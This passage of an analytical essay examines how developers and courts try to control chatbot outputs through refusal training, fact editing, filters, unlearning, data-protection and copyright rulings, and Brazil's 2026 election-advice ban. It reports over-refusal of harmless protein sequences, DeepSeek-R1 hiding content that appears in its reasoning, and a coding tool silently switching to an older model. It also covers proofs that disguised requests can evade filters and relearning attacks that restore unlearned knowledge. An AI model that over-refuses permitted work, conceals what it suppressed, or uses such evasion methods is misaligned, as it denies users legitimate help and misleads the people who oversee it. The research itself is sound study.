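For a broad subject, a developer can replace the pairs with written principles. In one such method, described by Ball and Hackemann, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and the results supply the preferences for further training. The developer can then change its policy by editing the principles and running the training again.

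Trained refusals can be much too broad. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models would screen protein sequences for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Some of these refusals may come from Anthropic's filters rather than from training. A regulator that counted only the refusals of toxins would rate Sonnet 5 slightly above Opus 4.8, even though Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many of the harmless sequences. A cap on wrongful refusals, like China's, would prevent that mistake.

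### Editing a single fact

Fact editing is meant to change one association in a model's weights without changing the others. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and ROME treats part of one middle layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key represents a subject, such as a landmark, and the value encodes what the model says about it.

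*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains how the method replaces "France" with "England" in a model's output. The engineer records the numbers that enter the chosen layer when the model reads the last piece of the subject's name. These form the key k. A search then finds a value v that would make the model output "England". Finally, the engineer adds a correction Δ to the layer's weight matrix W so that

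(W + Δ) · k ≈ v

Δ is a rank-one matrix, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which keeps the change simple. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains that the method also uses sample inputs whose outputs should stay the same when it searches for v.

Once the engineer has chosen a layer, an edit needs far less computing than fine-tuning. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, in one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. An engineer who corrected "Campact is funded by" might therefore leave "The federal government funds" unchanged. A follow-up method called MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once, but someone still has to list every fact in each direction.

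Facts related to the edited one are harder to keep accurate. The original ROME paper warns that even after a successful edit, the model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false. If an engineer changes who funds an association, the model may invent a founder or a budget consistent with the new funder. A court-ordered correction could therefore lead the model to make new false statements about the same claimant.

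A model can also compose an accusation that appears in no source, so its weights may contain no stored error to correct. Developers can still edit the weights to add the right answer.

Much of the published evidence on fact editing comes from small, old models. Even *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits of moral judgments, used OpenAI's 2019 model GPT2-XL for its main experiments and Llama-2-7b for a smaller one. No leading developer appears to have reported using fact editing to obey an order. For now it is a research technique, and a court should not assume it will work on a current chatbot.

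### What the theoretical results rule out

Some computer scientists have asked whether a perfect filter is possible. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud. A computer can always check whether an output contains a banned word.

Glukhov and colleagues first apply Rice's theorem, which holds that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They conclude that, because chatbots write programs, no filter can identify every harmful program among them. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and therefore does not strictly apply to real computers.

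Their other result does cover texts of limited length. If a model can disguise its answer in any way a user asks, and the user can reverse the disguise, a filter that doesn't know the disguise can't distinguish a harmless text from a hidden forbidden one. To be consistent, the filter would have to allow every text or none. This result assumes that the model follows complicated instructions without error. Models in 2023 often made errors, and today's models make fewer.

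*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computing to solve. It shows that, if such puzzles exist, one can construct a model and a set of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones, because only the model has time to solve the puzzle inside the prompt. The speed difference is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would take as much computing to run and would itself need checking.

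Their result about answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. They show that for any model, there is another model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs. They conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety.

Both papers prove that some model or request will defeat a filter, but they do not show how often this happens with ordinary users. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also point out that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and a statement that taxpayers finance Campact is fairly easy to recognise.

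How much the proofs matter also depends on who suffers the harm. A filter against weapons instructions fails if a single determined person gets past it. Defamation does its damage when unsuspecting readers believe it, and someone who works hard to make a chatbot repeat a claim already knows the claim is disputed. So for an order like Hamburg's, the everyday error rate matters much more than the worst case. A government that wants to hide a historical event faces a harder task, because citizens who suspect the official account have a reason to look for a way around the filter.

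### What DeepSeek-R1 leaves out of its answers

Evidence that suppressed content stays in a model comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each one. They also asked about 20 topics that are not especially sensitive in China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

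The model gave no answer on 12 topics. For four, DeepSeek's interface returned the message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned nothing. On another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Neither pattern occurred with the 20 comparison topics.

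An auditor who counted only refusals would have found suppression on fewer than 2 per cent of the topics. The model's reasoning reveals considerably more suppression, and it also shows that DeepSeek had kept information out of the answers without removing it from the weights. Because the researchers used the company's own interface, they could not fully separate the effect of the weights from that of later filtering.

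Counting keywords is a rough method because an answer can discuss a subject in other words. It can also miss suppression: about a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, but the model's reasoning and answers on history were often similar, possibly because the reasoning had already avoided the subject. So the visible reasoning is not a complete record of what a model could say.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers used words such as "government", "transparency" and "supervision" less often than V3's replies did. On broad themes, they more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper. This evidence is weaker because V3 comes from the same company and has its own style, and because words such as "dimension" and "core"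 were also among those most often missing. The claim about propaganda is based on a few words, one of which appeared more often in R1's answers on 49 topics and less often on 17.

### Damage to unrelated answers

Suppression can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 became up to about 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. These subjects were irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had taught the model to associate such words with negative behaviour, but it could not establish the cause from the model's output. If CrowdStrike is right, a company could receive unsafe software because of a rule about political speech.

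Bogen and colleagues write that suppressing one kind of output is likely to affect others, and that removing a set of facts from the training data may change answers about seemingly unrelated facts. Developers can't reliably predict which answers will change. Tests that cover only the banned content will miss these changes, so a developer that fine-tunes a model to obey an order should also repeat its tests of coding, medicine and other ordinary uses.

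Filters leave the main model's abilities intact, but they can mislead people about which model they are using. When Anthropic's coding tool sent a flagged prompt for Fable 5 to an older model, it recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Outside testers who did not search the logs could mistake the older model's work for Fable 5's.

### Once the weights are public

Anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can run the model without the developer's filters, instructions or country limits. A probe like Anthropic's doesn't help either, because they can choose not to use it.

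Anyone who copies a model's weights also gets the effects of its refusal training and fact edits. Qiu and colleagues warn that other companies can build products on DeepSeek's model and pass on its political limits without their users knowing. A Canadian business could thus end up applying a Chinese order it never received. A correction made for a German court would spread the same way, though most people would welcome that.

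Neither change is permanent, though. Later training can undo fine-tuning, and ROME's edits may be fairly easy to find because each adds a simple pattern to one layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use that pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact the edit concerned. This could help an outsider discover a secret political edit, or help someone restore a false claim that a court had prohibited.

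Timing is the larger problem for a claimant. A developer can train a model before release to avoid a statement only if it already knows about the statement, and most people discover a false claim about themselves after the model is in use. An order can make the developer fix the copy on its own servers and the next version it publishes. To stop the claim elsewhere, the claimant would have to find each company that runs an old copy and bring a separate case against it.

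## Whether knowledge can be removed from a trained model

If a developer could remove a false claim from a model's weights, later copies would lack it too, without needing a filter. Many people expect this kind of removal when a law gives them the right to have their data erased. But lawmakers wrote that right with databases in mind, and regulators and judges disagree about whether a model contains any data to erase.

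### What data protection law means by erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice.

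Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that noyb filed a privacy complaint in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block certain prompts.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children. The advocacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority, relying on the duty of accuracy, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model.

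By then ChatGPT no longer produced the story, and noyb attributed the change to the chatbot's new access to web search. The group argued that the false data might still be in the model, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by early December 2026. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR breaches, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

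DPC (2026), a record published through the European Data Protection Board, describes the settlement of a complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about an AI developer. The company searched its training data for the complainant's verified email address and found no instances. It then promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. Neither promise changes the weights of existing models. An email address is unusually easy to search for, whereas a search for a common name would return passages about many other people and miss passages that describe the person without naming them.

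European regulators have differed over whether a person could demand more. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and records how the fragments relate to each other, and the authority thought these relations no longer refer to an individual. On this view, people can demand changes to a chatbot's answers or to the training dataset, but not to the model's weights.

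The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December. It held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to show that people are very unlikely to obtain someone's data from it, either by deliberate extraction or through ordinary questions. Similarly, California's privacy law has recognised since January 2025 that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

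The Board has the better argument on the facts. A model that gives a politician's correct birthday without a web search must hold the date in some form, even if training has spread it widely across the weights. But the Board's test doesn't help Holmen much, because ChatGPT apparently made up the murders when he asked, so the weights may never have held a record of them that OpenAI could erase.

### Whether a model contains the songs it can recite

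Copyright courts have faced a similar question about whole texts. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) is the Munich regional court's judgment in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The suit concerned nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken".

GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. It returned recognisable versions of them. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers, and submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose short answers, strung together, produced lines from two of the songs. The judges replied that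 GEMA had obtained the lyrics with much simpler questions.

The court concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics. It compared the models to MP3 files, which store music in an altered and compressed form, and to a type of image file that scatters the picture's information throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show where in the weights a song was. The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or in the chatbot's answers, and allowed no grace period.

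A good filter could satisfy the ban on reproducing the lyrics in answers, but not the ban on keeping copies of them inside the model. The Munich court said that a copy still counts even if retrieving it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. On that reasoning, a developer that made the lyrics very hard to retrieve would still be in breach. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies might comply through internal guidelines, filters, and licences or retraining for future versions. Of these, only a licence or retraining deals with the copy in the weights.

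A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The judge described the weights as the product of patterns and features learnt during training. But she accepted that an intangible object could in principle be an infringing copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

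The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as directly contradictory. They do treat weights differently, but the claimants also made different arguments. GEMA showed that the models could reproduce nine specific texts. Getty mainly argued that Stable Diffusion became an infringing copy as soon as it was made, because its developer had copied Getty's pictures to train it. Weights could consist mostly of general patterns and still encode a few texts that appeared repeatedly in the training data. The Munich judges named repetition as the suspected cause of memorisation.

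Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to copies that arise incidentally in training. The same court again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno, in *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026). Neither judgment was final when the music site laut.de reported on the Suno ruling in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

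Getty has permission to appeal, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing, but no appeal judgment appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany, but perhaps not soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

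The copyright cases are only a partial guide to output orders, because a court can compare song lyrics a model reproduces with the original word for word, but it has no original to compare with a murder the model made up. A defamatory claim also does the same damage however it is worded.

### Deleting the whole model

Deleting the entire model certainly removes a claim, and the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to do this. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the pictures and the resulting models and algorithms. A year later the Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

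These companies had built specialised tools from data they should not have had, so deletion took away what they had gained by breaking the law. By contrast, one person's data is a minute part of what a general-purpose chatbot is trained on. Bogen and colleagues say that requiring a whole model to be erased at one person's request would be an extreme reading of Article 17. The European Data Protection Board lists deleting a model among the measures regulators can take after unlawful training, but regulators must consider whether it is proportionate. A court is unlikely to order xAI to destroy Grok over a sentence about Campact.

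### Training again without the data

Retraining a model without the unwanted material is the surest way to remove it. A developer can spread the cost by handling many deletion requests in one run, but people who submitted requests early then have to wait longer.

Even when a new model no longer produces the content, it can be hard to tell why. Training involves randomness, and Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data may answer the same question differently. If the old model accused someone of fraud and the new one does not, the cause may be the deletion or random variation in training.

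Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to avoid retraining on everything. Their method, SISA, works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice.
3. When a user asks a question, all the models answer and the system combines their answers, for example by a vote.
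4. When someone requests a deletion, the developer finds the shard with that person's data, goes back to the copy saved before the relevant slice, and trains only that model again.

The other models never saw the data, so they can stay as they are. How much work this saves depends on the number of requests. With S shards and K deletion requests that fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

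1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards and 30 requests, the chance that a given shard must be retrained is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A developer that handles the 30 requests together would therefore have to retrain almost 16 of the 20 models on average, which saves only about a fifth of the work. The method helps much more if the developer has to act on each request as it arrives, because it then retrains one shard per request. This takes about as much computing as one and a half full training runs, instead of 30.

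More shards would reduce the work further. With 1,000 shards, the same 30 requests would affect only about 3 per cent of them. But each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data, which would make a language model much worse. Running many models for every question would also be expensive. No leading chatbot is known to work this way.

The formula also assumes that each request concerns one item in one shard. If 100 pages repeat an accusation and the training data is split into 20 shards, on average more than 99 per cent of the shards will contain at least one of those pages, so the developer would have to retrain practically everything.

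### Changing the weights after training

Because retraining costs so much, most research on unlearning focuses on adjusting the existing weights. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose, called the forget set, and examples of what it should keep, called the retain set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. With p(y|x) again standing for the probability of answer y to question x, ordinary training reduces the loss

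L = −log p(y|x)

by moving the weights θ a small step in the direction that makes y more likely. Gradient ascent takes the same step backwards:

θ ← θ + η · ∇L

∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. Suppose y is the claim that taxpayers finance Campact. L is 1.6 if the probability of y is 20 per cent, 6.9 if it is one in a thousand, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. L has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. If it runs for too long, the model loses the ability to write sensible text on any subject. Developers usually combine the procedure with ordinary training on the retain set, which slows the damage.

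Negative preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent this collapse. It resembles the preference training that developers use to teach refusals, but it needs only the rejected answer. With p₀ for the original model's probability, it minimises

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

Working out the gradient shows why this is gentler. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

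w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so the two methods update the model equally strongly. As the answer becomes less likely, w shrinks. If β is 0.1 and the probability of a long answer has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰, w is about 0.02 and the training has almost stopped. That factor is less extreme than it looks, because a long answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Researchers still use these two methods most often, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026).

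Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the numbers that the model computes inside one of its layers while reading. Li and colleagues (2024) presented it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. RMU minimises

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(k) − h₀(k)‖²

In this formula, h(f) is the layer's numbers when the model reads a text from the forget set, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its strength. The first term replaces what the layer would normally compute about the subject with meaningless numbers. The second term compares the changed model's numbers for a text to be kept, h(k), with the original model's, h₀(k), and α sets the weight of this comparison. In one model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from about 64 to 31 per cent, when guessing would score 25. Accuracy on a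 test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

The model's answers suggested that it had lost nearly all of its knowledge of dangerous biology. But a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it is still in the model, which can no longer access it.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts or only suppresses them. They chose independent facts, so that knowing some would not help a model guess the rest. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, briefly retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the others. If unlearning had removed the others, the model should have done badly on them, because the retraining did not include them.

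After a little training on related material, the model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the facts it was supposed to unlearn. The unlearning methods had left most of the information in the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this effect to syntax, the way sentences are built. According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), unlearned models tend to acquire mechanisms that suppress the target knowledge without removing it. That fits what researchers found in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning sometimes contained political details that its answers left out.

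Unlearned content can return even if a developer never publishes its model's weights, because companies regularly fine-tune their models to improve coding or tone. If OpenAI had used unlearning to remove a false accusation, a later update on an unrelated subject could bring the accusation back, and OpenAI would notice only if it repeated its tests.

The best methods of 2026 score far better than older ones as long as nobody trains the model further. *BLADE* (2026) compares several methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers teach a model the authors' biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly which texts the model learned from. The figures below are for a model with 3 billion weights that had to forget 1 per cent of the material. Another AI model graded the answers, and each figure is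 an average over five runs.

| Method | Forgotten material still in answers (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Accuracy on the other material (2 is best) | Combined score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.585 | 1.807 | 0.432 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.335 | 1.849 | 0.587 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 1.230 | 1.843 | 0.640 |
| PDU | 0.615 | 1.722 | 0.828 |
| BLADE | 0.010 | 1.845 | 0.970 |

BLADE removed almost all of the targeted material from the models' answers and preserved other material as well as the older methods did. After the researchers retrained the models on the deleted material, both BLADE and PDU, its closest rival, performed worse. This test is less conclusive than Deeb and Roger's because a model that sees the deleted biographies again could be learning them afresh, so some recovery would be expected even after perfect removal. But BLADE's near-perfect score does not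 prove removal either, since it also measures only answers.

A more promising approach discards the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a heavily scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. Because the model it imitated no longer displayed the targeted knowledge, the copy learned little of it but regained the model's other knowledge. In their experiments, the copy resisted relearning the removed knowledge through further training about as well as a model retrained on data that excluded it, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. For a leading model, complying with a single court order this way would still be enormously expensive.

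### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer that knows before training what a model should not learn can filter it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They checked every document against a list of technical terms and passed the documents this flagged to a classifier. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

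The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, and they resisted learning this material for more than ten times as long as models treated after training. This is the best evidence so far that developers can keep a body of knowledge out of a model's weights.

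Leading models are far larger than the ones in this experiment, and a larger model might infer more of the missing information from the data that remains. The filtered models could also use that information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

A filter sometimes misses documents or deletes useful ones. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the harm from such mistakes by steering what a model learned about a subject into a designated set of weights, which they set to zero after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU. But the developer has to choose the subject before training, which is usually too early to help a claimant.

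### What removal leaves unsolved

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Two arise because removing information from a model is different from suppressing it in the model's outputs, and neither guarantees the other. For example, a model that has never seen a particular phone number may still produce it by chance, because it has seen many others.

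Removing a person's data from a model may also fail to keep information about her out of its outputs. Suppose a woman asks a developer to delete her data, and the developer retrains the model without it. A user then enters her age, address and occupation and asks about her health. Because the model has learned from data about thousands of similar people, it may correctly infer an illness that she wanted to keep private, even though the developer fully complied with her request.

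People can also use harmless-looking outputs to do harm. Someone may already have a dangerous recipe from another source and ask the model about only one step. No change to the model can account for what every user already has.

Removing targeted information from a model can also damage its other knowledge. A high-school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. If a developer relied on removing information to prevent a model from deriving them, it would have to remove the chemistry taught in that course.

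Unlearning can still be useful despite these mismatches. If a person objects only that a company used her data without consent, deleting the data and retraining the model resolves her complaint, even if the model can still make guesses about her. But someone like Holmen wants the accusation to stop, and the content of the weights matters to him only as far as it affects what people read.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov et al., 2024) explains that removed information can return through a prompt or a web search, because language models can learn from the text of a conversation without any change to their weights. The paper concludes that even perfect removal cannot control what a capable model produces, and that developers would still need filters.

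Their argument becomes stronger as models improve, because a better model needs fewer hints. It is weaker for private individuals, because a user who pastes in a false accusation has already read it and learns nothing new from the chatbot's reply. Web search is a bigger problem, since it can show the accusation to someone who had never heard of it. The law may also treat a model's training and its web search separately. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the Advocate General's view that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights by retrieving and reusing their articles in real time, whatever happened in training.

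### One accusation and one historical event

Even a single defamatory claim can be hard to remove if it doesn't come from the training data. Apparently no article in that data accused Holmen of murder, so OpenAI had nothing to delete. If it deleted every mention of him, the model would lose accurate details such as his home town, but it could still respond to his name with an invented biography, possibly a worse one.

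Other false claims come from true reports. The heise online article on Holmen mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal because it confused him with the people in his stories. To remove that association by deleting data, the developer would have to delete his journalism. Similarly, ChatGPT probably made its false claim about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, because his name appeared in so many articles about the scandal he had exposed. Without those articles, the model might no longer repeat the claim, but it would also contain no information about what he did and less about the people who were guilty.

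The claim about Campact would be hard to trace to a source. Grok may have drawn on accurate reports about other organisations that do receive federal funds, and xAI would then have to delete reporting on how the German government spends its budget. With an unlearning method, xAI would not need to find the source, because it could use the false sentence itself as the forget set. The tests described above suggest that Grok would then rarely repeat the claim, but might do so again after an update. For all three people and organisations, teaching the model the correct answer would take fewer resources and be more useful than trying to make it forget.

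A historical event such as the massacre around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is harder to filter out, because a huge number of true documents in the training data describe it. If a million documents mention it, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them leaves 10,000, which is plenty for a model to learn that soldiers killed protesters. The success of *Deep Ignorance* is a poor guide here because building a weapon takes many technical details. A model that has lost most of them is of little use for that purpose, but one surviving sentence is enough to reveal that a massacre took place.

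A developer trying to remove knowledge of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would also have to remove its consequences. The European Union has restricted arms sales to China since 1989. Zhao Ziyang, then the head of the Communist Party, lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and people in Hong Kong held a vigil every June for three decades. A model that retained these facts could infer that something terrible had happened in Beijing in June 1989, but removing them would lead it to give wrong or empty answers about European trade policy, the party's leadership and Hong Kong politics.

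A developer with enough money could probably train a model that knew very little about the massacre. Users could still paste in a paragraph about it from a foreign newspaper and discuss it with the model. To prevent that, the developer would also have to filter users' questions.

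## Brazil's 2026 ban on chatbots recommending candidates

Since March 2026, Brazil's electoral court has barred chatbots from telling voters which candidate to choose. Chatbots may still say who is running for president and what each candidate proposes, and the court did not ask developers to remove anything from their models. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) put almost the same questions to seven chatbots before and after the ban. Rules on AI output are rarely tested this way, and the result was not what the court wanted.

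### What the rule forbids

In Brazil the judiciary runs elections. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises the vote, settles disputes about it and writes the detailed rules. On 2 March 2026 its seven members unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755*, seven months before the first round on 4 October.

Article 28, paragraph 1-C, bars online providers that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances. Their systems also may not give opinions, state a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, "directly or indirectly". The same paragraph prohibits sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

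The entire ban applies even if the user asks for the prohibited content. Without this provision, the ban would do little, because chatbots seldom bring up elections on their own and a developer could argue that the voter had wanted an opinion.

Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, wrote that it aimed to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. He wanted to leave leaflets and street events freer than online campaigning because algorithms cannot manipulate them. He devoted one sentence of his opinion to the chatbot ban and cited no evidence that a chatbot's advice had ever changed a vote.

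The rule protects the president's opponents as much as the president, so it belongs with the limits that protect the vote rather than the government. But its wording is very broad. If a user asks whether a candidate has a criminal conviction, a truthful "yes" disfavours that candidate at least indirectly, and the paragraph makes no exception for accurate facts.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the court's powers reach. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, election lawyer Fernando Neisser says a resolution can spell out how a law applies but "cannot create a new penalty, a new crime or a new unlawful act". Congress widened the court's authority over digital technology in 2009, but Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, calls the rules on AI largely uncharted territory because no statute explicitly addresses the subject.

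João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, expected compliance to require structural changes to AI systems because it would be difficult to make a separate version of a model just for the election. That probably overstates the problem, since a developer can leave the model unchanged and add an instruction or a filter for users in Brazil. He also doubted whether foreign companies would comply at all, and that concern was better founded.

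### Seven chatbots, asked twice

ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) reports the first round of tests. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude in March, before the court published the resolution. They opened a new free account with each service and started a new conversation for each question, so that earlier chats could not affect the answers.

The researchers asked questions a voter might type, including who is running for president this year, who to vote for, and who the best candidate is, both overall and on crime, health or the economy. They also asked who the best candidate for governor is in São Paulo, Bahia, Rio Grande do Sul, Goiás and Pará, and whether voting in Brazil can be trusted. In May, about two months after the rule took effect, they asked the same questions again, except that one about the voting machines replaced the last two,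 on trust in the vote and in the electoral courts.

In the second report, also called *Boca de IA* (2026), the average share of answers that ranked candidates had risen from 66 to 78 per cent. The table shows the results for each product and the share of May answers that mentioned an official source, such as the electoral court, or cited the press, polls or other websites.

| Product | Ranked candidates, March | Ranked candidates, May | Official source, May | Press, polls or other sites, May |
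|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 25% | 83% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 58% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 33% | 100% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 8% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 30% | 75% |

### Why the average rose

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without it, the average of the other six products falls slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent.

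In March, Meta AI routinely declined to answer political questions. When asked who would be the best president for health policy, it replied that the choice was personal and offered to look up the candidates' plans. In early April, Meta replaced the underlying Llama model with one from a new series called Muse. By May, every answer that ITS Rio assessed contained a list, table or hierarchy of candidates. Some also had a section on social media discussion, with references to Instagram and Facebook profiles.

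ITS Rio says only that the new model may explain the difference, but this is by far the most likely explanation, since a product rarely goes from never doing something to always doing it by chance. Meta had apparently been doing what the rule requires before it existed, and stopped a month after it took effect. The refusals ended when the model changed, whether they had come from the Llama model's training or from a filter around it. A developer that replaces its model has to test again for everything courts and regulators have told it to prevent.

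The other changes are harder to interpret because the May percentages correspond to 11 answers per product, so a single answer changes the result by about nine points. ChatGPT's rise from 82 to 91 per cent is one more answer that ranked candidates, and Grok's fall is two fewer. Even much of DeepSeek's drop, from eight answers to four, could be due to randomness in how chatbots generate text.

By May there were also more polls and firmer candidacies, which gave a chatbot with web search more material for ranking candidates. The study has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the resolution, so it cannot establish that the ban failed to restrain anyone, let alone that it made matters worse. It does show that two months after a binding prohibition, products from seven well-known companies were all still doing what ITS Rio understood the rule to forbid.

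### What counts as ranking

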